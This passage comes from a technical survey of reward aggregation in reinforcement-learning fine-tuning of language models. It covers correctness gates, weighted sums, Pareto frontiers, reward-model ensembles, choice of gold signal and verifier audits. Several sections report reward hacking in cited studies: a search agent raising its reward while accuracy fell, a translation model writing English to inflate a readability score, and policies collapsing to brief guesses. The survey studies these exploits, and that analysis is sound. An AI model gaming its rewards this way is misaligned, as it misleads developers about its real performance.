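|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 46.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Product of the three | 49.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 |

Training on the answer reward alone gave 47.3 on MathVision and 61.4 on LogicVista, so averaging in the extra rewards did slightly worse than leaving them out. The choice of language model to judge the reasoning made little difference, as MathVision scores ranged from 48.4 to 49.7 across three judges.

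The product treats its factors symmetrically, so it is closer to Li's minimum than to the anchored gate. It probably succeeded because its conditions are easy to satisfy together. Shu and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on 400,000 worked examples and removed trivial or unsolvable problems, so the model could probably earn the full reward fairly often from the start.

In *H²R* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter maths model earns 0.6 for a correct answer and up to 0.4 more for its intermediate steps. A gate sets the whole reward to zero if the answer is wrong. Accuracy was 45.65% with this gate, 41.30% with a softened version and 39.13% without a gate. These percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the differences may be only a few problems.

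Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better, using search tools to check the facts. They rewarded it for choosing the right tools only when its final verdict was correct. Without this condition, the model searched far too much. With no reward for tool use at all, it stopped searching, guessed, and became less accurate. For the version without this condition, they report only training curves and observed behaviour, so it is unclear how much the excess searching reduced accuracy.

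The longest account comes from Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent on the sum of five terms. One was F1, the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text, and the other three penalized excessive searches, repeated queries and invalid tool calls. By step 1,000 the training reward had climbed to about 0.50, but the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma ended this exploitation by multiplying the four behavioural terms by a smooth gate:

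$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\cdot(\text{behavioural terms}).$$

The factor $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when $F_1$ is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A later run without the gate, but with other stabilizing measures, performed worse than the gated run but did not collapse. A run trained on $F_1$ alone did collapse. The gate therefore seems to have improved the result, but it does not seem to have been essential for stable training.

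A checkable answer doesn't guarantee a reproducible score. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma could not determine which was right. Possible causes include the test files, the code that extracts the answer and the state of the search index. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the drop from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma also measured a standard deviation of about five points between training runs with different random seeds. With that much variation, confirming a three-point difference takes about 44 runs per rule. If the image model's runs vary as much, the advantage of the product in *SAIL-RL* needs replication.

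If the gate rarely opens, Verma suggests fine-tuning the model on worked examples first, giving partial credit for nearly correct answers, or beginning with easier problems. For tasks with many steps, such as filling in a web form, Verma recommends keeping the rewards for valid format and safe behaviour outside the gate, so that the model still learns something when every attempt fails.

Li's results suggest that a gate on correctness can work even when correct answers are scarce. It worked for the smaller Qwen model, which began with 6.8% of its responses correct. The gate rewards exactly the same responses as correctness alone does, so training with it stalls only where training on correctness alone would.

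## Trade-off plots without a single truth

Correctness works as a gold signal when it matters far more than anything else, but a developer who wants an assistant to be helpful, safe and brief may have no single measure of quality. One developer would accept a longer answer to make it safer and another wouldn't, and neither is wrong. On the multi-objective view, a study should leave that choice to the developer and show which combinations of helpfulness, safety and brevity each aggregation rule can reach.

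### Dominance, frontiers and hypervolume

Write $v_i(\pi)$ for the average score of policy $\pi$ on objective $i$. Policy $\pi$ Pareto-dominates $\pi'$ if

$$v_i(\pi)\ge v_i(\pi')\ \text{for every } i\quad\text{and}\quad v_j(\pi)>v_j(\pi')\ \text{for at least one } j.$$

The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that discarding the dominated policies requires assuming only that more of one objective is better when the others stay the same.

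One training run gives one point on the plot. To trace a frontier for a weighted sum, researchers train a policy for each of several weightings, plot the average scores and drop the dominated points. For a gate, they can vary the threshold (for example, Llama 2's safety threshold of 0.15) or the size of the bonus. If one rule's frontier lies outside another's everywhere, the first rule is better for any developer who cares about these averages, but the frontiers often cross.

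Hypervolume reduces a frontier to one number. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, define it for a set of points $A$ and a reference point $r$ as

$$\mathrm{HV}(A;r)=\Lambda\Big(\bigcup_{a\in A}\{x: r_j\le x_j\le a_j\ \text{for all } j\}\Big),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the area for two objectives and the volume for three. Suppose one rule yields a single policy at (0.6, 0.6) and another yields two, at (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9). Measured from (0, 0), the hypervolumes are 0.36 and 0.45, so the second rule wins. Measured from (0.3, 0.3), they are 0.09 and 0, so the first rule wins. The reference point therefore expresses a judgement about the lowest acceptable scores. The number of points matters too. Choosing between the second rule's two policies by coin flip gives average scores of (0.6, 0.6), and plotting that mixture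 raises the rule's hypervolume from 0.45 to 0.54 without any further training.

In *Rewarded soups*, an early study of such frontiers for language models, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to trace them with fewer training runs. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a reward for complete summaries and another on a reward for factual ones. They then averaged the two networks' parameters in varying proportions, which gave a frontier from only two training runs. They scored each frontier by the area between it and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news summaries, the averaged networks scored 0.367 and a sweep of reward weights scored 0.340. On Reddit summaries, the averaged networks scored 1.176 and the sweep scored 1.186. The axes showed scores on test prompts from the same two reward models used in training.

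### What weighted sums can reach

A common criticism of weighted sums is that they miss part of the frontier. The 2014 survey gives an example with three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. If a policy must always take the same action, none of the three dominates another. With weight $w$ on the first objective and $1-w$ on the second, the third action scores 1, so it can be selected only if $3w\le1$ and $3(1-w)\le1$. No $w$ meets both conditions, because the first requires $w\le1/3$ and the second requires $w\ge2/3$. No weighted sum therefore selects the third action, although it is on the frontier.

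This changes if a policy may randomize, as language models normally do. Taking each of the first two actions half the time earns (1.5, 1.5) on average, which dominates the third action's (1, 1). The third action is then no longer on the frontier, so the weighted sum misses nothing. In general, randomizing makes the set of reachable averages convex, with deterministic policies at its corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that for $K$ objectives, a mixture of at most $K$ Pareto-optimal deterministic policies is enough to maximize any strictly increasing function of the averages. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomize, but not if they must be deterministic. *Panacea* (2024) proves a similar result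 for language models, assuming the set of reachable scores is convex.

Lu and colleagues motivate their method partly by claiming that fixed weights provably miss non-convex parts of the frontier. This is too strong for language models. A particular network may be unable to represent every mixture, and training may not find the best policy for a given weighting, but a developer can always choose at random between two trained networks. Changing the weights during training may still help by making optimization more effective.

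Weighted sums do make the trade-off hard to control. In the example, equal weights give a score of 1.5 to the first action, the second action and every mixture of the two. Moving $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the best policy from always taking the second action to always taking the first. A KL penalty smooths this jump. If the starting policy takes each action a third of the time and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy earns (1.38, 1.38) at $w=0.5$ and (1.73, 1.05) at $w=0.6$. However, both points lie inside the frontier, on which the two averages add up to 3.

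Qiu and colleagues recommend another rule, Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from a target on any objective. With equal weights and a target of 3 on both objectives, it selects (1.5, 1.5). It resembles the minimum rules used in language-model training, but it applies to a policy's average scores rather than to the scores of each response.

### Equal averages, different joint success

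Suppose half of policy A's responses are helpful but harmful, and the other half are harmless but unhelpful. Half of policy B's responses are both helpful and harmless, and the other half are neither. The gate in the table requires harmlessness and adds a bonus for helpfulness.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average harmlessness | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Responses that are both | 0% | 50% |
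| Average reward, equal sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average reward, minimum | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average reward, gate with $\lambda=1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A plot of averages shows policies A and B as the same point, even though A never gives a response that a user would want and B does so half the time. Developers use a minimum or a gate to get more responses that users would want, and this plot cannot show whether they succeeded.

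The literature on multi-objective reinforcement learning has names for the two ways of scoring. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), one can apply a utility function $u$ to the average outcome or average the utility of each outcome:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[R]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[u(R)\big].$$

If $u$ is the minimum, the first formula gives 0.5 for both policies, and the second gives 0 for A and 0.5 for B. If $u$ is a weighted sum, the two formulas always give the same value. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) notes that the Pareto frontier belongs to the first approach because it is defined using expected returns. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) says the second approach is important when the utility function represents risk, fairness or another non-linear preference over complete outcomes. One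 such preference is wanting each response to be both safe and useful.

Dominance can even eliminate the better policy. If policy B succeeds on both objectives only 40% of the time and fails on both otherwise, its averages are (0.4, 0.4). Policy A then dominates B and removes it from the frontier, although B is still the only policy that ever gives a response that is both helpful and harmless. The defence of weighted sums has the same weakness, because the mixture that averages (1.5, 1.5) consists entirely of (3, 0) and (0, 3) outcomes, while the action it dominates scores something on both objectives every time. Weighted sums can reach the whole frontier of averages, but that frontier may leave out the policy a developer wants.

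If a share $a$ of responses meets one yes-or-no criterion and a share $b$ meets another, the share that meets both lies between

$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(a,b).$$

At (0.9, 0.9) this range is 0.8 to 0.9, so the averages leave little uncertainty about the joint success rate. At (0.5, 0.5) the range is 0 to 0.5. Researchers can remove the uncertainty by counting joint successes, as Wang and colleagues did with their joint win rate and Li and colleagues did with their rate of responses that were both correct and short.

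### A gate on a plot of accuracy and length

Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for the length reward, with and without a gate that gave this reward only for correct answers. They plotted accuracy against the share of over-long responses on two benchmarks, MATH and the harder AIME. Both axes were training criteria, but a program can check them exactly, so a policy had little room to earn undeserved scores.

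Without the gate, the sweep produced hardly any frontier, because lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. With the gate, the share rose steadily as the weight fell, so a developer could choose a trade-off by setting the weight.

The table shows the AIME results with a length weight of 1. Liu and colleagues did not report the share of responses that were both correct and within the limit, so the last column gives the range that the bounds above allow.

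| Policy | Accuracy | Over-long | Correct and within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 55.4% | 85.6% | 0–14.4% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% | 48.1–50.2% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% | 52.9–53.1% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 24.1–53.3% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 45.4–57.7% |

With the gate, GDPO dominates GRPO. Adding the gate to GDPO raised accuracy on AIME by 4.6 points but also raised the share of over-long responses by 12.1 points, so neither version dominates. The same trade-off appeared on two of the other four benchmarks, and on the remaining two (MATH and Minerva) the ungated version dominates by a small margin. The gate therefore mostly moved the policy along the frontier. It may have raised or lowered the share of AIME responses that met both criteria, because the range for the gated policy includes the whole range for the ungated one.

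### When the axes are the trained rewards

Most objectives are harder to check than accuracy and length. If the plot's axes are the same imperfect rewards used to train the policies, policies that exploit flaws in those rewards push the frontier outward, which looks like progress.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using two rewards. BLEURT, a learned metric, scored accuracy, and jReadability scored how easy the Japanese was to read. Under GRPO, the advantage mostly follows the reward that varies more. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage's correlations with them are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO standardizes each reward separately, which makes both correlations 0.71.

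GPT-4o-mini, which had no part in training, compared each policy's translations with the starting policy's and considered both accuracy and readability. The table gives the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The area column shows each policy's own hypervolume, measured from (0, 0).

| Policy | BLEURT | jReadability | Area | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 50.0% |
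| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 35.6% |
| Dr.GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 68.8% |

Ranking the three training methods by area reverses their order by win rate. Under GRPO, the model had learned to raise its readability score by writing in English, which contains no difficult Japanese words. No other policy in the table dominates GRPO's, so a frontier drawn on the trained rewards would include it.

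The same exploit appeared in translation into Chinese, where 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs under GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% under MO-GRPO. After Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, while MO-GRPO's rose only from 71.7% to 74.0%, so most of the difference between the two methods had come from a single flaw in one reward.

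In another experiment, on following general instructions, both axes were rewards used in training: a reward model's score, which tends to favour long answers, and a score for staying close to a reference length. For a Qwen model, GRPO moved the scores from (5.55, 0.42) to (5.81, 0.36), and MO-GRPO moved them to (5.51, 0.44). Ichihara and colleagues count it as a success that MO-GRPO stayed close to the starting point. But a policy with no training at all would also stay there, and without a held-out measure the plot can't show whether the responses improved.

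An independent judge exposes the exploit, but a single win rate again reduces quality to one gold score, which the multi-objective view is meant to avoid. A held-out frontier would need a separate independent measure for each objective, such as one set of human ratings for accuracy and another for readability.

A policy that exploits its rewards can stay on the Pareto frontier even when the measures are exact. The policy that MO-GRPO produced in Li's experiments gives bare guesses and is always brief, so a more accurate policy that sometimes writes long answers cannot dominate it. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues don't accept Pareto optimality among the training rewards as sufficient evidence of quality.

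### Dynamic weights and joint domination

Lu and colleagues plot only the objectives they train on. In their main experiments, they train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems with rule-based rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Their more flexible method recalculates the weights at each step, giving more weight to an objective if its gradient is large or aligned with the other objectives' gradients. With GRPO, the points on this method's frontier averaged 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.98. The best fixed weighting for accuracy also averaged 83.6%, but with 831 tokens and a clarity score of 0.948.

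These figures are averages over all the policies on a frontier, which makes them hard to interpret. Adding a policy that gives very brief but less accurate answers can enlarge a frontier and still lower its average accuracy. Lu and colleagues warn that better averages do not guarantee dominance, and they provide the full plots. Accuracy and length are easy to verify, but the clarity score comes from the same rules used to train the model, so it may partly reflect a learned format.

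*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the joint domination rate as the share of images that beat the starting model's image on every reward. The paper's method, PG-OT, trains an image generator to move each image's scores toward the best trade-offs found for the same prompt. On ICT and HP, the two rewards that best predict human preferences, PG-OT achieved a rate of 47.98%, against 29.53% for the best of four weighted sums. On all four rewards, it achieved 17.10%, against 13.42%.

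These axes were also training rewards, and the comparison has two other problems. PG-OT drops rewards that show signs of exploitation during training, while the weighted sums kept all four, so the aggregation rule was not the only difference. PG-OT's reported 11-point lead on two rewards is also doubtful. The baseline, a model trained on HP alone, beat the starting model on 52.45% of images by ICT and 90.26% by HP. Those figures imply that it won by both rewards on at least 42.7% of images, but the paper reports 36.15%. If the separate win rates are right and come from the same images, PG-OT's lead is at most about 5 points.

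PG-OT's joint win rate is almost exactly the product of its separate win rates ($0.5643\times0.8523=0.481$). Its advantage therefore came from winning more often on the individual rewards, mainly HP, and there is no sign that it made the two wins coincide more often than they would by chance.

Ba and colleagues also used more convincing measures, which played no part in training. PG-OT had the highest average on all three held-out scorers, though by small margins. Ten people also compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT's images to the starting model's 76.3% of the time, to those of a model trained on HP alone 61.3% of the time, and to those of a weighted-sum model 79.6% of the time. PG-OT beat the weighted-sum model at least as often as it beat the starting model, so the weighted sum may not have improved the images, even though it raised the average of all four training rewards.

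## How the choice of truth changes which rule wins

Researchers choose a gold signal separately from the policies they train, so they can score the same finished policies against more than one definition of quality. The ranking of combination rules can change with the gold signal. A rule that looks badly exploited under one signal can look harmless, or even best, under another.

### The weights inside the true reward

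Li and colleagues make this dependence explicit in their model of shortcuts and attempts, where training on the equal sum produces a policy that only takes shortcuts. As before, $\eta$ is the probability that a response is both correct and brief, and $\rho$ is the probability that any other attempt is correct. If the developer's true reward is $w_PP+w_AA$, the average true reward of an attempt exceeds that of a shortcut by

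$$(1-\eta)(\rho w_P-w_A).$$

The collapse is therefore multi-reward hacking exactly when $\rho w_P>w_A$. The table uses $\rho=0.9$ and $\eta=0.1$.

| True reward | Shortcut | Attempt | Does the collapse count as hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.10 | 0.91 | Yes |
| $0.9P+0.1A$ | 0.19 | 0.83 | Yes |
| $0.5P+0.5A$ | 0.55 | 0.505 | No |
| Correct and brief together | 0.10 | 0.10 | No, they tie |

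The weights used in the true reward can also change how the same run looks on a plot. Li and colleagues start one simulation with 45% attempts, 5% shortcuts and 50% empty responses. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the true reward starts at 0.38, rises while attempts replace empty responses, and then falls to 0.19 as shortcuts take over, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization. With equal weights, it starts at 0.25 and ends at 0.55, its highest possible value.

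The condition also depends on how hard the task is. If the two weights add up to 1, the collapse counts as hacking only when brevity's weight is below $\rho/(1+\rho)$, which is 47% for $\rho=0.9$ and 17% for $\rho=0.2$. With true weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, a brief guess is the better response to any problem where $\rho$ is below 1/9. If a developer finds that absurd, their true reward isn't additive. If brevity adds value only to a correct answer, the true reward is a gate, and attempts are better whenever $\rho$ is above zero.

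Trained models give a similar result. When Li and colleagues trained their smaller Qwen model with the brevity reward, the gated policy was correct on roughly 27% of single attempts and brief on 55%. The equal-sum policy was correct on about 12% and almost always brief. Under an additive true reward, the gated policy scores higher only if correctness has more than about three quarters of the weight. If only responses that are both correct and brief count, the gated policy scores 16.4% and the equal-sum policy 11.9%.

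### When the mean wins and when the minimum wins

A reward model's error is its score minus the gold score, so changing the gold signal also changes the errors of the models in an ensemble. The best way to combine the models depends on how those errors are distributed.

Suppose that gold scores are normally distributed with variance 1, and that each of five reward models gives a response its gold score plus an independent normal error, also with variance 1. The correlation between a combined score and gold is

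$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\text{variance of the combined error}}}.$$

A single model's reward has a correlation of 0.71 with the gold reward. Averaging five models cuts the error variance to 0.2 and raises the correlation to 0.91. The smallest of five independent errors has a variance of about 0.45, so taking the minimum raises the correlation to only 0.83. The minimum is also 1.16 lower than gold on average, but this constant offset doesn't change the ranking. The mean wins here because it cancels errors, whereas the minimum uses only the model that gives the lowest score.

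Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that lowers its gold score to −2, and one of the five models overrates such responses by 40 points. This error raises the mean by 8 points, enough to rank a flawed response above any ordinary one. It doesn't raise the minimum, because the other four models give flawed responses low scores. If all five models overrate them, neither rule protects against the error. The table shows the average gold score of the response each rule selects.

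| | Mean, best of 16 | Minimum, best of 16 | Mean, best of 1,000 | Minimum, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| One model overrates the flaw | 1.6 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| All five overrate the flaw | 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The amount of optimization matters because a batch of 16 contains a flawed response only 1.6% of the time, compared with 63% for a batch of 1,000. In the second row, the mean is slightly ahead at 16 samples but far behind at 1,000. This fits Coste and colleagues' PPO results, in which the policy trained on the mean seemed to drift toward responses that some proxies overrated.

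Changing the gold signal can reverse the result in the second row. Suppose the gold judge overrates the flaw just as the one faulty model does. It gives flawed responses a score of 38, so at 1,000 samples the mean's average gold score is about 25, while the minimum's is still 2.8. The mean would appear to be the clear winner, although the responses it selects are much worse than the minimum's. There is a milder version of this risk when the judge is trained on the same preference data as the proxies, like the main evaluator in Eisenstein's experiments.

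### Each rule as an assumption about uncertainty

The formula from which Hahami and colleagues derive the mean, the minimum and the penalized mean rests on an assumption about uncertainty. They replace the single reward with a probability distribution $p$ over possible rewards for a response, which an ensemble approximates by giving each model's score equal probability. An imaginary adversary then picks a worse distribution $Q$, but pays for moving away from $p$:

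$$\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-R/\beta}\big].$$

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward $R$ by $e^{-R/\beta}$ and rescales, which shifts weight to the lowest scores. This shift is penalized heavily when $\beta$ is large and barely when $\beta$ is near zero, so the formula moves from the mean to the minimum as $\beta$ falls.

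One of their illustrations has ten reward models, of which eight give a suspect response a high score and two give it a low one. With scores of 3 and −1, the mean is 2.2 and the minimum is −1. The other rules fall between them or, in one case, below both:

| $\beta$ | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact formula | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 2.06 | 2.07 |
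| 1 | 93% | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | nearly 100% | −0.60 | −2.92 |

The penalized mean in the last column is exact when the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, but these ten scores form two clusters. With a small $\beta$, the penalized mean drops below the lowest score that any model gave. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores can justify such a value. They still recommend the penalized mean as the default for small ensembles, because the rest of the distribution's shape is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% for five models.

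A cautious rule also rests on an assumption. Hahami and colleagues derive another formula with the opposite sign, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{R/\beta}]$, from a Bayesian argument that averages over the uncertainty instead of guarding against the worst case. With $\beta=1$, it gives the suspect response a reward of 2.78, which is above the mean, so disagreement raises a response's reward. Only a gold signal can show whether the two models that gave the suspect response lower rewards were right. The paper explains what each rule assumes but has no experiments to test which assumption holds for real reward models.

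### When the models err together

The adversary can only redistribute weight among scores that some model gave, so the formula can't correct an error that every model shares. Afrin and Shihab show how quickly shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. If $J$ models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $c$, then the error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,c\Big).$$

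This is the variance that $J/(1+(J-1)c)$ independent models would have. In the five-model example, $c = 0.5$ makes the ensemble equivalent to only 1.7 independent models. The mean's correlation with gold falls from 0.91 to 0.79 and the minimum's from 0.83 to 0.76, so the gap between the two rules shrinks. When the errors are identical, both rules perform like a single model.

Disagreement between models gives the wrong warning in this case. Its expected size, measured by the variance of the scores for one response, is

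$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-c),$$

which falls as the errors become more alike. A rule that penalizes disagreement therefore subtracts least when the ensemble deserves the least trust.

Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone can't reveal a shared error applies to the choice of truth. If we add any function $h$ of the response that averages zero to the true quality, and subtract $h$ from every model's error, the observed scores stay the same, so they fit the original truth and the altered one equally well. Estimating the shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

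In their experiments, four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They also compared six rules on grade-school maths problems, using exact answers as the gold signal. A 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and each rule selected one using the scores of five reward models. For 44 problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. Of these 44, the mean selected a correct answer on 12, the minimum on 13, and the best single reward model on 9. The mean and the minimum differ by only one problem, so the experiment can't show which is better. The model's answers were right only 3% of the time, which also made differences between the rules hard to detect.

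### Two gold judges that disagree

Afrin and Shihab also scored selected responses with two gold judges, which were large reward models from different families and outside the ensemble. They drew eight responses per prompt from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and scored them with both judges. The rank correlation between the judges was 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders.

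The regret, which is how far the ensemble's choice fell short of the best available response, also depended on the judge. It was 3.8 under one judge and 6.1 under the other on maths problems, and 4.0 and 7.3 on open-ended prompts. Some of that difference may come from the judges' scales. Scale differences can't explain the negative correlation, which suggests that two studies of open-ended chat could rank the same policies in opposite orders because they used different judges. This check covered only one way of combining scores, so it doesn't show whether a gate and a sum would swap ranks under a different judge.

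A noisy judge is a smaller problem than a biased one. Random noise in the gold score lowers its correlation with every combined score by the same factor, so it makes the rules harder to tell apart but doesn't favour any of them. It also distorts estimates of shared error, because the same noise enters every model's measured error. In a simulation where the true variance of the mean's error was 0.625, adding noise with variance 1 to the gold score raised the estimate to 1.626.

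Afrin and Shihab remove this distortion by using two gold signals. They calculate the models' errors against each signal, then take the covariance of the two sets of errors. The noise cancels if it is independent between the signals, and in the simulation the estimate returned to 0.623. Two related language models may well make the same mistakes, so the method is most credible with measures that work differently, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge.

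### Auditing a gate on the policy's own outputs

A gate can be no more reliable than the checker that decides whether its condition holds. A natural way to monitor the checker is to test whether its scores predict full success on fresh responses from the policy. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that this audit can make the checker look as if it is failing just because the policy has improved.

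Let $F$ be the condition that the checker assesses and $M$ everything else that success requires, so that a response succeeds only if it satisfies both. The audit uses AUC, the probability that the checker gives a random success a higher score than a random failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Let $q$ be the share of failures that already satisfy $F$ and fail only on $M$. A perfect checker for $F$ always ranks a success above a failure that violates $F$, but it gives the same score to a success and a failure that satisfies $F$. Its AUC is therefore

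$$(1-q)\cdot1+q\cdot\tfrac12=1-\frac q2.$$

As the policy learns to satisfy $F$, most of the remaining failures come from $M$, so $q$ rises and the perfect checker's AUC falls toward chance.

Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on a task in which Qwen models design small rocket engines. $F$ requires a design to be printable and to fit the available space, $M$ requires its mass to be close to a target, and a simulator checks both exactly. For each requirement, the starting policy wrote 16 designs. A learned critic scored each design separately for feasibility and mass, and an aggregation rule ranked the designs. They then trained the policy with DPO on 4,000 pairs of high- and low-ranked designs. The sum added the two scores. The hard gate ranked designs by their mass score if their predicted chance of being feasible was at least 50%, and subtracted a large penalty otherwise.

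Training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the sum raised the share of feasible designs from 26% to 87%. Over the same period, a perfect feasibility checker's AUC in the audit fell from 0.833 to 0.515. The learned checker's results were similar:

| Policy | $q$ | AUC against full success | AUC, successes against infeasible designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, sum | 0.970 | 0.532 | 0.966 |
| 1.5B, hard gate | 0.916 | 0.535 | 0.944 |
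| 7B, sum | 0.984 | 0.494 | 0.987 |
| 7B, hard gate | 0.953 | 0.583 | 0.962 |

The last column shows that the gate's checker still separates successful designs from infeasible ones almost perfectly, but a developer who looked only at the third column would conclude that it had stopped working. A low reading can also mean real exploitation, and the audit alone can't distinguish the two cases. In another experiment, for example, an image-style generative model trained against the critic found designs that the critic rated 99.99% likely to be feasible, but only 1.8% were.

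A worse checker can score higher in the audit. In the first row, a perfect checker would get 0.515 and the learned one gets 0.532, because the learned checker's scores happen to contain a little information about mass. The perfect checker would score higher than the learned one once $q$ exceeds 0.64.

Retraining the checker in response to such a reading can make it worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on a second task, in which language models choose settings for a heartbeat detector and $F$ is a limit on delay, computation and memory. They retrained two kinds of checker on trained policies' outputs, labelled by full success. Before retraining, the checkers perfectly separated acceptable from unacceptable settings on the starting policies' outputs. Afterwards, their AUC was between 0.52 and 0.91. When the retrained checkers were used as the gate for choosing among 16 candidates, more of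 the chosen settings violated the limits. Labelling the data by $F$ instead of full success helped in most cases, but one checker's AUC still fell to 0.77 because the trained policies produced few violations for it to learn from.

The repair is to audit and retrain the checker on failures of its own condition. If the trained policy no longer produces enough of them, developers can add failures from the starting policy. They can also build two test sets with known shares $q_1$ and $q_2$, measure an AUC on each, and solve for the checker's AUC on its own failures:

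$$\frac{q_2\,\mathrm{AUC}_1-q_1\,\mathrm{AUC}_2}{q_2-q_1}.$$

With shares of 0.2 and 0.8, a perfect checker scores 0.9 and 0.6, and the formula correctly returns 1. The two sets must draw on the same pools of failures and differ only in the mixture. In the heartbeat experiment, adding outputs from the starting policy to the retraining data kept every checker's AUC at 1.000.

### The same engine designs under a stricter test

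In the engine experiment, Cieślak and Łubiński also directly rescored policies trained with gates and sums. After training, they tested the stored designs with a physical model of whether the engine would survive at least 20 firings. Neither the critic nor the original policies had used this model. They also trained a policy with a second gate that required survival. The table shows how often the design chosen from 16 candidates succeeded, with the same selection procedure used for every policy.

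| Policy | Original truth | Original truth and survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, equal sum | 60% | 26% |
| 1.5B, sum with feasibility weight 0.1 | 77% | 29% |
| 1.5B, hard gate | 76% | 30% |
| 1.5B, hard gate that includes survival | 69% | 37% |
| 7B, equal sum | 41% | 23% |
| 7B, hard gate | 56% | 20% |

Under the stricter truth, the gate's lead over the equal sum shrinks from 16 points to 4 for the smaller model, and the gate that includes survival moves from third place to first. For the larger model, the equal sum overtakes the gate. Cieślak and Łubiński had predicted that the gate would keep its lead in every run, but it lost in two of the three 7B runs. Three runs are too few to establish that the sum is better under the stricter truth, but they do show that the gate's clear lead under the original truth doesn't hold there.

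The designs suggest why. The 7B gated policy matched the target mass better, but its engines had larger cooling channels, which slowed the air passing through them. Their typical wall temperature was 604 °C, compared with 409 °C under the sum. Only 31% of the gated policy's feasible designs survived, compared with 54% under the sum. The gate protected only the condition it contained, so a condition that the developers had left out had no protection.

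The second row also weakens the original finding that the gate was better. The feasibility scores varied about ten times as much as the mass scores, so the equal sum mostly ranked designs by feasibility. With the feasibility weight reduced to 0.1, the sum matched the gate, and a weight of 0.05 did the same for the 7B model. DPO uses fixed pairs and, unlike GRPO, has no standardization step that could cancel a small weight. When Cieślak and Łubiński trained the smaller model with GRPO instead, a soft version of the gate beat the equal sum by only 49% to 46% under the original truth.

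Finding a good weight was less reliable on the heartbeat task. A recipe that had given a weight near 0.1 on the engine task gave one here with which a Phi model reached 52%, compared with 72% for the gate. A weight tuned on validation data also reached 72%, but on the engine task the same kind of tuning had given a weight of 0.005, and the resulting policy succeeded only 57% of the time.

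## Whether equal KL distance means equal optimization

Researchers usually compare aggregation rules at the same KL budget, although Gao and colleagues warned about using KL distance to compare different optimization methods. The same problem may arise when comparing different rules under one method, depending partly on how researchers calculate the distance.

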